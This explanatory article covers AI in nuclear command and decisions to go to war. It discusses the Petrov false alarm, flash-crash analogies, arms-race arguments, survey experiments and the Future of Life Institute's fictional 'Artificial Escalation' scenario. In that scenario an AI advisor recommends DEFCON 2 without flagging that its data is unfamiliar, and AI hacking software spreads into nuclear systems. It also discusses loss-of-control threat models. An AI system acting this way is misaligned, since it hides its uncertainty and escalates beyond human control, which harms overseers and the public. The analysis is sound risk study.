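# AI safety advocates' warnings about AI in military command and decisions to go to war

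## How could AI affect a decision to go to war, and who is worried about it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to plan supplies, sort intelligence, guide drones and pick out targets. Some of this software can influence decisions to start or widen a war. Some people who work on catastrophic risks from AI, along with a few from government and business, warn that AI in military command could turn a crisis into a major war that no leader chose, and at worst a nuclear one. Three well-known statements of this warning are a chapter in the book *The Age of AI* (2021) by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, the Center for AI Safety's writing on military competition (from 2023), and the Future of Life Institute's film "Artificial Escalation" (2023).

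Nuclear weapons are the clearest case to start with, because the procedure for using them is partly public and there is very little time to decide.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. Every nuclear state arranges it differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the sequence of steps in the American system.

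Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch, and operators assess whether the signal is real. If it looks like an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers, who describe the apparent attack. The head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation. The president then chooses from a book of prepared plans or, if time allows, asks for a new one. The president uses personal codes to confirm their identity, and the order goes out. Neither the advisers nor Congress can veto the order, and nobody could call it back. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command whom the Congressional Research Service cites, estimated that land-based missiles would fire within two minutes and submarines within fifteen.

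A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. If the president wants to fire before the attack lands, detection, assessment, the conference and the launch must all happen within that time. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think this leaves the president under ten minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, once officers have ruled out a false alarm and left enough time to launch the land-based missiles.

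The time to decide is this short only under launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that American planners wrote launch-on-warning options into the nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Such options still exist. The United States also has a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, mainly because submarines at sea are hard to find. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that a president may therefore "ride out" an attack and respond later, though the losses would be catastrophic if the warning was true. Defenders of launch on warning reply that it strengthens deterrence and that no president today would take an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack.

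### Where AI could enter

AI is most likely to enter the decision through the analysis of sensor data. American early-warning systems are already semi-automated, and Agahi reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, and software that spots a failing sensor or confirms a launch sooner would give the president better information and more time. But interpreting a launch is harder than detecting one, because its meaning depends on the political situation. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence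 in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), a Future of Life Institute review of other people's research, also notes that developers would have to train these systems largely on simulated data, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack.

Decision-support software analyses a situation and recommends options to a person, who then decides. In a nuclear setting, it might estimate the size and aim of an attack, rank the possible replies, or draw up target lists. Dumbacher expects AI to appear in nuclear planning as well as in intelligence and early warning, though most of the current American modernisation simply replaces analogue equipment with digital.

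AI could also recommend or trigger a higher state of alert. This risk is easy to overlook because no weapons are fired at this stage. But when bombers leave their bases to escape an attack, the other side can mistake this for preparation to strike. It may then raise its own alert, which seems to confirm both governments' fears. This is called inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens because of steps whose effect on the other side was not intended.

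The most extreme case is automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union came close to it with Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand". According to *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023), officers could switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If its sensors then found signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved. Some American commentators have called for a US version with AI, but senior defence officials have rejected the idea. Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in automating the launch decision.

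The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, has tried to sort uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by their effect on stability. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a few uses looked stabilising on balance, especially in communications, while the great majority were either uncertain or destabilising. Because the "uncertain" category is broad, the results are a better argument for judging each use separately than for a general conclusion about AI in these systems.

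### AI that informs and AI that decides

Official promises mostly concern who makes the final decision. American policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, and President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the same principle in 2024. Britain has promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI its strategic systems contain. These commitments rule out letting a machine decide, but software could still filter the sensor data, estimate the odds of an attack and put one option at the top of the list before a human gives the order.

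Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 commitment while in government, sees the main danger in AI that feeds inaccurate information into intelligence or command systems. Keeping a human in the loop, so that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out, is a weak protection if that person has only information from the machine to go on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgement should count against it, makes the protection weaker.

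AI safety advocates call for meaningful human control, which means approval by a person who has the time, information and understanding to refuse. The Future of Life Institute describes a demanding version, in which people are central to choosing the targets and when, where and how to use force, as well as to the final decision. By that standard, a president with three minutes and a single computer-generated assessment would not be in control, even with the final say. Much the same could be true without AI, since the short timetable for such decisions dates from the Cold War.

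### The false alarm of 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a warning computer shows how much the information given to commanders can matter. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. As Physics Today recounts, he reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Sunlight on high clouds, in a rare alignment with the satellites, had caused the false alarm.

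Specialists on the Soviet forces doubt the popular story that Petrov saved the world. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) repeats that story, saying that Soviet protocol called for a nuclear counterstrike and that one would probably have followed if Petrov had passed the warning on. But the alarm went up the chain automatically, and at least three levels of command above Petrov's still had to assess it. The Soviet Union had also designed its forces to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, so it would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, notes that a counterstrike was in any case a decision for Soviet leaders. A more plausible danger, which Chatham House describes, was a preliminary command that would have readied the command system to pass on a launch order. Nobody knows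 what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the false alarm could have started a nuclear war if an AI had been in control. That applies only to an AI with authority to launch, which the Soviet warning computer never had. The episode is better evidence of the danger of trusting a warning computer too much. The computer wrongly reported an attack with high confidence, and Petrov caught the error because he knew things that were not in the satellite data, namely how an American attack would probably look and how unreliable the equipment was. An officer with more faith in the computer might have confirmed the alarm.

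### The flash crash and the idea of a flash war

Petrov had to decide whether to trust a single machine. A different problem arises when automated systems on several sides respond to one another. The standard example comes from finance.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with American share prices already falling, a fund manager's program began selling E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fall in E-Mini prices spread to ordinary shares. Schapiro (2010), then head of the US Securities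 and Exchange Commission, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9 percent by 2.42 and lost another 573 points, or roughly 5.5 percent, in the next five minutes.

An automatic safeguard then halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), of the company that ran the exchange, testified that buyers returned and the contract rose more than 40 points within three minutes of the restart. The crash came from the way the programs reacted to one another, though no single program was designed to cause it.

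A flash war is the military counterpart of a stock-market flash crash: a war that automated systems start or widen faster than people can step in. Paul Scharre, a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, drew the comparison in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), but stressed that battlefields have no equivalent of an exchange's circuit breakers. An exchange can pause every trader at once because all of them trade under its rules, whereas two hostile armies answer to no common authority. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar risk as artificial escalation, meaning inadvertent escalation in which rival AI systems react to each other in a feedback loop.

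The analogy fits some weapons better than others. Cyberattacks and air defences can act in seconds or less, but a long-range missile takes half an hour to arrive, so a missile exchange cannot happen at the speed of share trading. If a flash war became nuclear, the rapid escalation would more likely come before any nuclear exchange, in a conventional clash or a burst of alerts that left leaders with a crisis they did not understand.

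### Who raised the alarm

Concern about computers in nuclear command predates the current AI boom. The computer scientist Alan Borning questioned their role in the late 1980s, and the Soviet scholar Boris Raushenbakh warned of the "grave danger" of fully computerised battle systems. Researchers studying global catastrophic risk nevertheless wrote little about military AI for a long time. Maas and colleagues found only a few exceptions when they reviewed that literature in 2023. Researchers had focused on future AI systems at least as capable as humans, usually in civilian settings, and had treated older military technologies mainly as a source of historical lessons.

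In the chapter, Maas and colleagues assess whether either of two main scenarios could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world within a few years. One is a mass attack with swarms of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without a human operator. They thought this unlikely to kill that many people soon, citing a 2019 forecast that the world's militaries would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. The war in Ukraine has since far exceeded that figure, which weakens this part of their argument. Their stronger point is that states that want to kill on that scale already have nuclear weapons.

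The second scenario, AI combined with nuclear weapons, seemed to them considerably more dangerous. They describe six routes to escalation:

- AI that takes over part of the launch decision
- a faster pace of conflict, which leaves people less time to think
- failures in systems that NC3 depends on, such as electricity grids
- false or distorted information reaching leaders
- AI-assisted cyberattacks on NC3
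- wider effects on the nuclear balance, for example if a state comes to doubt its second-strike capability

Several of these risks don't require any AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). For example, a government that merely believes its rival has a decisive AI advantage may rush a decision.

None of the six routes requires an AI with its own goals. For example, a warning system can mistake clouds for missiles without having any goals. This separates the danger from the better-known fear that a highly capable system might pursue its own goals against human wishes. Hendrycks and colleagues put the two dangers in different categories. "Rogue AIs" covers the control of systems more intelligent than people, while military escalation falls under "AI race", where competition pushes governments to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control. The two dangers could still combine,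 since a military that had given AI wide authority over weapons would have more to lose if the AI turned out to have its own goals.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs. The center is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023, signed by many leading AI researchers and executives, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, is also concerned with extreme risks from technology. In March 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Before "Artificial Escalation", it had campaigned against autonomous weapons with its "Slaughterbots" films.

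Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, who wrote *The Age of AI*, did not belong to the AI safety community. Kissinger, who died in 2023, made his name in the 1950s as a writer on nuclear strategy and later served as US national security adviser and secretary of state. Huttenlocher is a computer scientist and the first dean of the college of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Schmidt ran Google for a decade and has long pressed the US military to adopt AI faster. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged the US government to affirm publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

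## Why would leaders hand decisions to machines they do not trust?

The main reason is fear of a rival. A general may doubt an AI system and still want it if going without it means facing an enemy whose forces react in seconds. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher examine this problem through the history of deterrence, and the Center for AI Safety through the logic of arms races.

### What *The Age of AI* asks of leaders

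The book's fifth chapter, "Security and World Order", treats AI mainly as a problem for deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Deterrence works only if each government can judge roughly how strong its rival is and what would provoke it. Gardels recounts in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, an essay on the book, that American and Soviet leaders stayed in direct contact during the Cold War, and that arms control agreements let each side count the other's warheads and launchers.

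AI makes it harder for governments to judge each other's military capabilities and intentions, as Schmidt explains in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*. Inspectors can count warheads, but AI software changes as it learns, and its owner can copy it and run it on fairly small machines. Even the owner may not know how well an AI weapon will perform in a given situation. Intentions are harder to read because commanders expect a human opponent. An AI system that flies an aircraft or searches for targets may follow a logic that the other side can't interpret, and it may not respond to the usual signals and feints. Governments that can't judge a rival's capabilities and intentions tend to plan for the worst.

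Kissinger said that AI's speed would make it "problematical in crisis situations" (Fortune, 2023). Schmidt gives the example of a cyberattack too fast for the victim to assess. A government that feared such an attack might authorise software to strike back on its own, or even to strike first if it detected preparations for an attack.

Kissinger and his co-authors set leaders several tasks, which Gardels quotes or summarises:

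- Leaders of rival states should talk regularly, before a crisis begins.
- The leading cyber and AI powers should compare their military doctrines, so that each understands the other's motives and red lines.
- Nuclear states should review their fail-safe systems, including the protection of command and early-warning systems against cyberattack.
- The major technological powers should agree on ways to lengthen decision time when tension is high.
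- The major AI powers should try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, using diplomacy and the threat of force.

A state can review its own warning systems without trusting anyone. Schmidt concedes that agreed limits on AI are much harder, because they must bind both sides and nobody can yet reliably verify that a rival lacks a particular system. The opacity that makes AI dangerous for deterrence therefore also hinders a treaty.

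None of the three authors wants armed forces to do without AI. They write that defences "will have to be automated", provided that people keep control and bear final responsibility for using advanced weapons in a crisis. Newsweek's introduction to *Machines Don't Blink* (2021), its excerpt from the book, also describes them as concluding that humans remain essential. According to Gizmodo Australia, the first report of the AI commission that Schmidt chaired urged Washington to resist calls for global limits on AI weapons and to bring the armed forces closer to private industry. The book's warning is thus limited to systems that take irreversible steps faster than people can think, and it leaves open how fast a defence can become before human control is only nominal.

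### How a race could remove people from decisions

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition could push militaries to hand decisions to AI even if every leader sees the danger. Modern sensors produce more information than officers can absorb. AI sorts it quickly, so the side that uses AI can act sooner, and its rival then needs AI to keep up. As both sides speed up, people become less able to follow the fighting, and commanders come under pressure to let the software decide because a human would be too slow.

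Automatic retaliation could escalate a single error. Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program revealed by a leak in 2014. The agency was developing it to detect and block cyberattacks without human help, and some suggested it might one day launch counterattacks too. If several states had such systems, a false alarm in one could start a flash war. AI could also help attackers hide their identity, which could lead a victim to retaliate against the wrong country.

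Autonomous weapons add a political risk, because a leader who sends machines does not have to explain soldiers' deaths to the public. Remote-controlled drones already offer this advantage, but they need human operators, and an enemy can jam their communications. Weapons that choose their own targets would have neither limitation. This part of the argument concerns wars that leaders start on purpose, and it applies best to attacks on weak opponents. In a war between nuclear powers, retaliation could kill the attacker's citizens even if it sent few soldiers to the front.

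Hendrycks and colleagues combine most of these pressures in a short story called "Automated Warfare". Officials begin by asking AI systems for the most promising plan, and find the answers reliably better than those of human planners. Then a new technology makes attacks faster and harder to detect. Fearing a surprise attack, military leaders reluctantly give the systems more and more control over retaliation. They would prefer that every country automated less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. Eventually a system wrongly detects an attack and retaliates at once. The other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone works out how it began.

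The leaders in the story largely trust the AI's advice, with good reason, and mainly distrust each other. The first steps are therefore believable, since an officer who ignores advice with a good record needs a strong excuse. The last step, in which governments authorise machines to launch major attacks, is harder to believe, at least for nuclear weapons, because Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a less dramatic outcome, which would not require any government to announce a change of policy. Humans stay in the loop, but events move so quickly that they reflexively click "accept, accept, accept".

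### A 10 percent risk of extinction against a 99 percent risk of defeat

Hendrycks and colleagues give a numerical example of how a rational leader could make a disastrous choice. In it, military leaders estimate that more autonomous weapons would bring a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that refraining would bring a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the first figure as a risk of human extinction and suggest that the leaders might accept it.

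As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose a leader faces a 99% chance of defeat without automating and a 10% chance of losing control by automating. Suppose also that automating removes the risk of defeat entirely, that losing control always means extinction, and that the leader wants to minimise expected harm, meaning the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad it is. Expected harm is then 0.99 times the harm of defeat if the leader refrains, and 0.10 times the harm of extinction if the leader automates. Automating looks better only if the leader believes extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat.

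This calculation ignores the rival's choice. If both sides automate, and each independently runs a 10 percent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 percent. Neither side has an advantage any more. Suppose also that evenly matched sides each have a 50 percent chance of defeat, and that a side which refrains while its rival automates has a 99 percent chance of defeat if humanity survives. One side then faces these risks:

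| Who automates | Risk of extinction | Risk of defeat without extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0% | 50% |
| This side only | 10% | 0% |
| The rival only | 10% | 89.1% |
| Both sides | 19% | 40.5% |

If each side considers extinction less than five times as bad as defeat, each gains by automating, regardless of what the other does. But if they consider extinction more than half as bad as defeat, both are worse off when both automate than when neither does. When both conditions hold, the two sides face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

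With these numbers, the trap disappears for a leader who thinks extinction is more than 5.4 times as bad as defeat. That leader should refrain from automating even if the rival already has. Many people would put the ratio far higher, since extinction would kill the leader's own population along with everyone else. If a race continues, it is more likely because leaders doubt the danger than because they put the ratio too low. If they put the risk of losing control at 1 percent instead of 10, the threshold in the first calculation rises from 9.9 to 99.

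Some historical evidence supports the idea that rivalry makes leaders tolerate great risks. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. But he was estimating a danger he already faced, not choosing those odds in advance. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, were far more cautious. They considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses this case to show how much more caution is possible, though it dates the decision to after Germany's defeat, when the pressure to win a race had eased.

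The example is also about superhuman AI, which is very different from the software in a missile-warning centre. For nuclear command today, the relevant danger is accidental nuclear war, and the benefit of automation is mainly protection against a surprise attack. A country with missile submarines at sea already has much of that protection.

### Which states would be tempted?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) is by Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. Such a state can wait, so it gains little from a faster response and has more reason to worry about unreliable software.

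Horowitz thinks this may help explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system. While the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board because of the nuclear mission. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, an underwater drone, though experts disagree about how close it is to deployment. Horowitz expects that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could also be more tempted by automation than states with secure arsenals.

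This limits the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues, who write as if competition pushed all militaries in the same direction. It is less reassuring in a crisis, because a single state that automates too much could be enough to start a war. Horowitz also notes that states unsure of their second-strike capability may be the least willing to sign an agreement that keeps humans in control of nuclear launches.

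Horowitz argues that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may welcome machines that cannot disobey. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to give anyone or anything else the power to make important decisions. In China, for instance, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. The two views are compatible, because autocrats could keep the important decisions and replace everyone below them with machines. That would remove the officers who might question a false alarm or refuse an order.

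AI could also weaken governments' confidence in their deterrents, which Horowitz's theory relies on. Drones and sensor networks might track mobile missile launchers or submarines, and a government that feared for its deterrent might then feel pressure to strike first. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. A launcher can move after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives, and small underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. But his theory depends on how secure a government feels, and a government can misjudge how secure it is.

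He also accepts part of the argument about speed. If AI makes conventional war much faster, a state may fear losing before its leaders have time to think. It could then adopt launch on warning or give lower commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Either step would raise the risk of nuclear war, even if the state kept AI out of its nuclear forces.

Horowitz identifies two things that weigh against this. Armed forces want equipment that works, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as its performance warrants. The early period would be the most dangerous, because officials would be enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that is still unreliable. They would be trusting the machine too much rather than knowingly gambling on one they doubt. Horowitz says there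 is not yet enough evidence to test these ideas, so his account of second-strike confidence remains a theory with some supporting examples.

### Would an automated threat be more believable?

A leader might also want an automated system because it could make nuclear threats more credible. Such threats are often hard to believe, since carrying one out against another nuclear power would invite ruin. The economist Thomas Schelling compared these confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A machine that launches automatically could make a threat credible in the same way, because nobody could call off the attack.

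*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first, President Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some read that the threat was not automated, and others that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically. The members of parliament in the third experiment read both versions of the threat.

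Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with an explicit threat in which Putin kept the decision. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent under the other. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped the sentence giving a computer the final say. The automated threat was still more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on support for crossing the line.

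The third experiment is the most relevant because its participants were 117 members of parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about the same level after the automated threat (39.1 percent) as after the explicit human one (38.5 percent). Yet support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a machine they could not bargain with, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

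The results give leaders only a weak reason to automate. A vague warning had already led the politicians to put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent, so nearly all of the extra credibility came from making the threat explicit, which requires no AI. In the scenario, participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government would find hard to prove to its enemies. The experiments measured how people respond to such a threat, not whether any leader would make one.

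The second-strike argument has a gap. A state with a secure arsenal doesn't need to automate out of fear, but it could still see an advantage in automating if it wants to take territory and frighten others into staying away.

### Does the threat of sabotage help?

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded in 2023 that rivals should cooperate, because a destructive AI arms race benefits nobody. Two years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang relied much more on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that seeks dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, must expect rivals to sabotage its project. The possible attacks range from covert tampering and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities, although the three authors think missile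 strikes are probably unnecessary. The plan also aims to stop a reckless race, and it includes inspections, crisis hotlines, clear signals about what would provoke an attack, and explicit human approval of severe or escalatory strikes. But it creates a new way for war to start. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. Kissinger and his co-authors had warned that AI makes a rival's strength especially hard to judge. Under this plan, a government could have to rely on such uncertain evidence when deciding whether to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

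## What does the film "Artificial Escalation" show, and what did its makers ask for?

The Future of Life Institute's film *Artificial Escalation*, released in July 2023, shows a nuclear war that starts even though no government lets machines launch major attacks on their own. Commanders keep the authority to decide but still lose control of events. In the Center for AI Safety's story "Automated Warfare", by contrast, machines are allowed to launch such attacks. The film is short, so its backstory, a timeline of events, is a better guide to the argument.

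### From a stray drone to a nuclear war

In the backstory, a fictional company sells TLDR, a decision-support system, to the US military in 2027. Its developers train it on simulations and the advice of human experts until it agrees closely with the experts but works much faster. It enters full service in 2030 and gives sound advice in several incidents around Taiwan. China builds a similar system, TLDR-China.

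The crisis begins on 26 October 2032. The times below are a.m. in the US Mountain zone.

| Time | Event | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2.18 | A Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace | Nobody |
| About 2.22 | Taiwan shoots it down | Taiwanese commanders, from a list of options TLDR provides |
| 2.26 | China launches an experimental AI cyberattack on Taiwan's military network | Chinese commanders, on TLDR-China's advice |
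| 2.27 | The attack spreads to US nuclear command, which goes on higher alert | Software spreads the attack; a US operator accepts the alert |
| 2.28 | American and Chinese systems raise their alerts in response to each other | Software |
| 2.32–2.41 | The US goes to DEFCON 2, its second-highest alert level; China sends underwater drones closer to US missile submarines | People on both sides, accepting AI recommendations |
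| 2.43 | A drone explodes beside the USS Nebraska and sinks it | The drone's software, after the crew fires a decoy torpedo |
| By 3.15 | A US cyberattack disables 176 Chinese nuclear warheads | The US president |
| 3.32 | Taiwan fires 34 cruise missiles at Chinese bases | Taiwan, following a war plan |
| 3.51 | China launches 376 nuclear warheads | China, under launch on warning |
| 3.55 | The US launches 699 nuclear warheads | The United States |

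The American launch comes 97 minutes after the drone malfunctions. After further strikes, 1,023 warheads have reached their targets in the two countries. Several hundred million people die in the first week. Soot from the fires then blocks the sun and ruins harvests, leaving nearly 8 billion people to starve. On its web page for the film, the Future of Life Institute gives a lower estimate, that such a nuclear winter could kill two in three people on Earth.

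The feedback loop behind the film's title takes 24 seconds. Thirteen seconds after 2.28, a Chinese system that monitors American nuclear command goes on higher alert. TLDR detects this and readies American missile defences, which it can do without approval. TLDR-China has learned from human experts that the United States would ready those defences at the start of a first strike, but American planners had planned to wait until late in a crisis, to avoid alarming China. TLDR-China orders Chinese missile launchers to move or take protective measures. This procedure also feeds false data to American information systems, though nobody chose to do that.

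The submarine sinks because of a gap in a drone's instructions. Its programmers barred it from attacking a missile submarine without a coded order, but also set it to destroy itself if it faces capture. When the decoy torpedo approaches, the drone blows itself up close enough to breach the submarine's hull. Chinese commanders don't know what has happened, while American leaders believe China has sunk a nuclear-armed submarine.

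### Which causes have to do with AI?

Some of the causes are failures of AI or of the people who set it up. TLDR recommends DEFCON 2 without warning that its data are unlike anything in its training. Officers treat the recommendation almost as an order. TLDR's developers also made it overreact to any threat when the response would be nonlethal, reasoning that an operator could always overrule it. China's hacking software is only discouraged from entering nuclear systems, although a firm prohibition was possible.

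Other causes are decisions about nuclear weapons that governments could make without any AI. China has given up its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, stopped storing warheads apart from missiles, and adopted launch on warning. The United States has supplied Taiwan with cruise missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and has not allowed inspections. The 34 missiles are conventional and need 30 to 90 minutes to arrive, which is long enough to explain this to Beijing. But the two sides have no working hotline, and China would probably not have believed the message.

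In the film, AI failures create a crisis that nuclear policies then turn into nuclear war. There would have been no sunken submarine to avenge without the hacking software and the underwater drone. China could still have waited for the cruise missiles to land and learned that they were conventional if it had not had a policy of launch on warning. A clash over Taiwan that involved no AI could end the same way.

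Speed also matters less in the film than its publicity suggests. The automated exchange of alerts is over in minutes, but American leaders then spend up to half an hour deciding how to respond to the loss of the submarine, and China launches 19 minutes after Taiwan does. Cold War leaders faced deadlines at least as short.

### Possible is not the same as likely

A chain of events can be believable at every step and still be improbable as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that the war needs ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The whole chain then has about an 11 percent chance of happening. If each step has a 50 percent chance, that falls to about 0.1 percent. Adding detail to a story therefore makes it less probable, even though it also makes it more vivid.

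The writers also chose steps that lead to disaster. The backstory calls several government decisions unwise or unfortunate, and the war depends on nearly all of them. The institute describes the result as "plausible and illustrative" and links to expert forecasts for some of its elements, but does not estimate how likely the whole scenario is.

But many other chains of events could lead to the same kind of war, and the total risk is the chance that at least one of them happens. A single story can't measure that risk, but it can show how a war might start even though nobody wanted one and no AI had authority to launch. It also shows planners specific points where they could break the chain.

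### The institute's case against AI in nuclear command

Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark of the institute published an article with the film, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial Escalation*. They call AI in nuclear command (NC3) "a terrible idea" and give five reasons:

- Rival AI systems may push each other to extremes that testing them separately would not reveal.
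- The simulated data used for training must guess at an enemy's capabilities.
- Networked systems are open to hacking and to false training data, and a failure in one part can spread.
- AI-generated misinformation makes it harder to know what is true, just as automation reduces direct contact between adversaries.
- People under stress tend to defer to a machine whose reasoning they can't follow.

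The three conclude that people can lose control of AI without a rogue system or a malicious user, by willingly handing over control "under the illusion that they still have it". The article calls this the most realistic of the three ways to lose control, and argues that having a human in the loop is therefore not enough.

The DEFCON 2 decision in the backstory fits this claim well, but other human decisions in it do not. Taiwan's commanders choose to escalate by shooting down the drone, and China's cyber command has been looking for an excuse to test its new weapon. The president approves the sabotage of Chinese warheads because human advisers are excited about it. These people are reckless, but they aren't deferring to a machine. The script isn't evidence of how often real operators defer, which would have to be measured in experiments.

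In an interview with TIME, Tegmark responded to the suggestion that military guardrails could stop AI from deciding who lives and dies. He said that the US government opposed a treaty that would force its adversaries to adopt such guardrails, that guardrails would not fix problems such as hacking or false information, and that nominal human involvement is not meaningful control. The first point is a reason to want a treaty, but one country's guardrails could still be useful without one. In the backstory, the United States could have interrupted the exchange of alerts on its own by requiring approval before TLDR readied the missile defences.

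### Six requests to the US government

The institute's detailed requests came four months after the film. Chaudhry and Klein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, asked the United States to:

1. ban or tightly restrict AI in the riskiest military decisions, and require meaningful human control at every step of nuclear decision-making, not only the last;
2. require meaningful human control by law for any potentially lethal use of conventional weapons;
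3. promise never to start a nuclear war, and expand crisis hotlines with rival states;
4. set an example for other countries in the military use of AI, and strengthen nuclear treaties and norms;
5. audit and stress-test military AI before buying it;
6. pay for research on AI risks in nuclear command, including ways to reduce automation bias, verify intelligence and improve these systems without AI.

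The second and fifth requests matter because several of the systems that cause the war in the backstory are outside nuclear command. A ban limited to NC3 would not cover the hacking software or the underwater drones, which are conventional weapons. Chaudhry and Klein point out that the Pentagon's existing rule on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a future administration could interpret loosely or change.

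The list omits launch on warning, although the backstory depends on it. An American promise not to strike first might have calmed China, but only if China had believed it after a cyberattack on its missiles. The Future of Life Institute's July 2023 primer includes taking weapons off launch-on-warning alert and mentions a rule that no launch decision should rest on a single source of information. But the primer is a literature review and does not reflect the institute's own policy positions.

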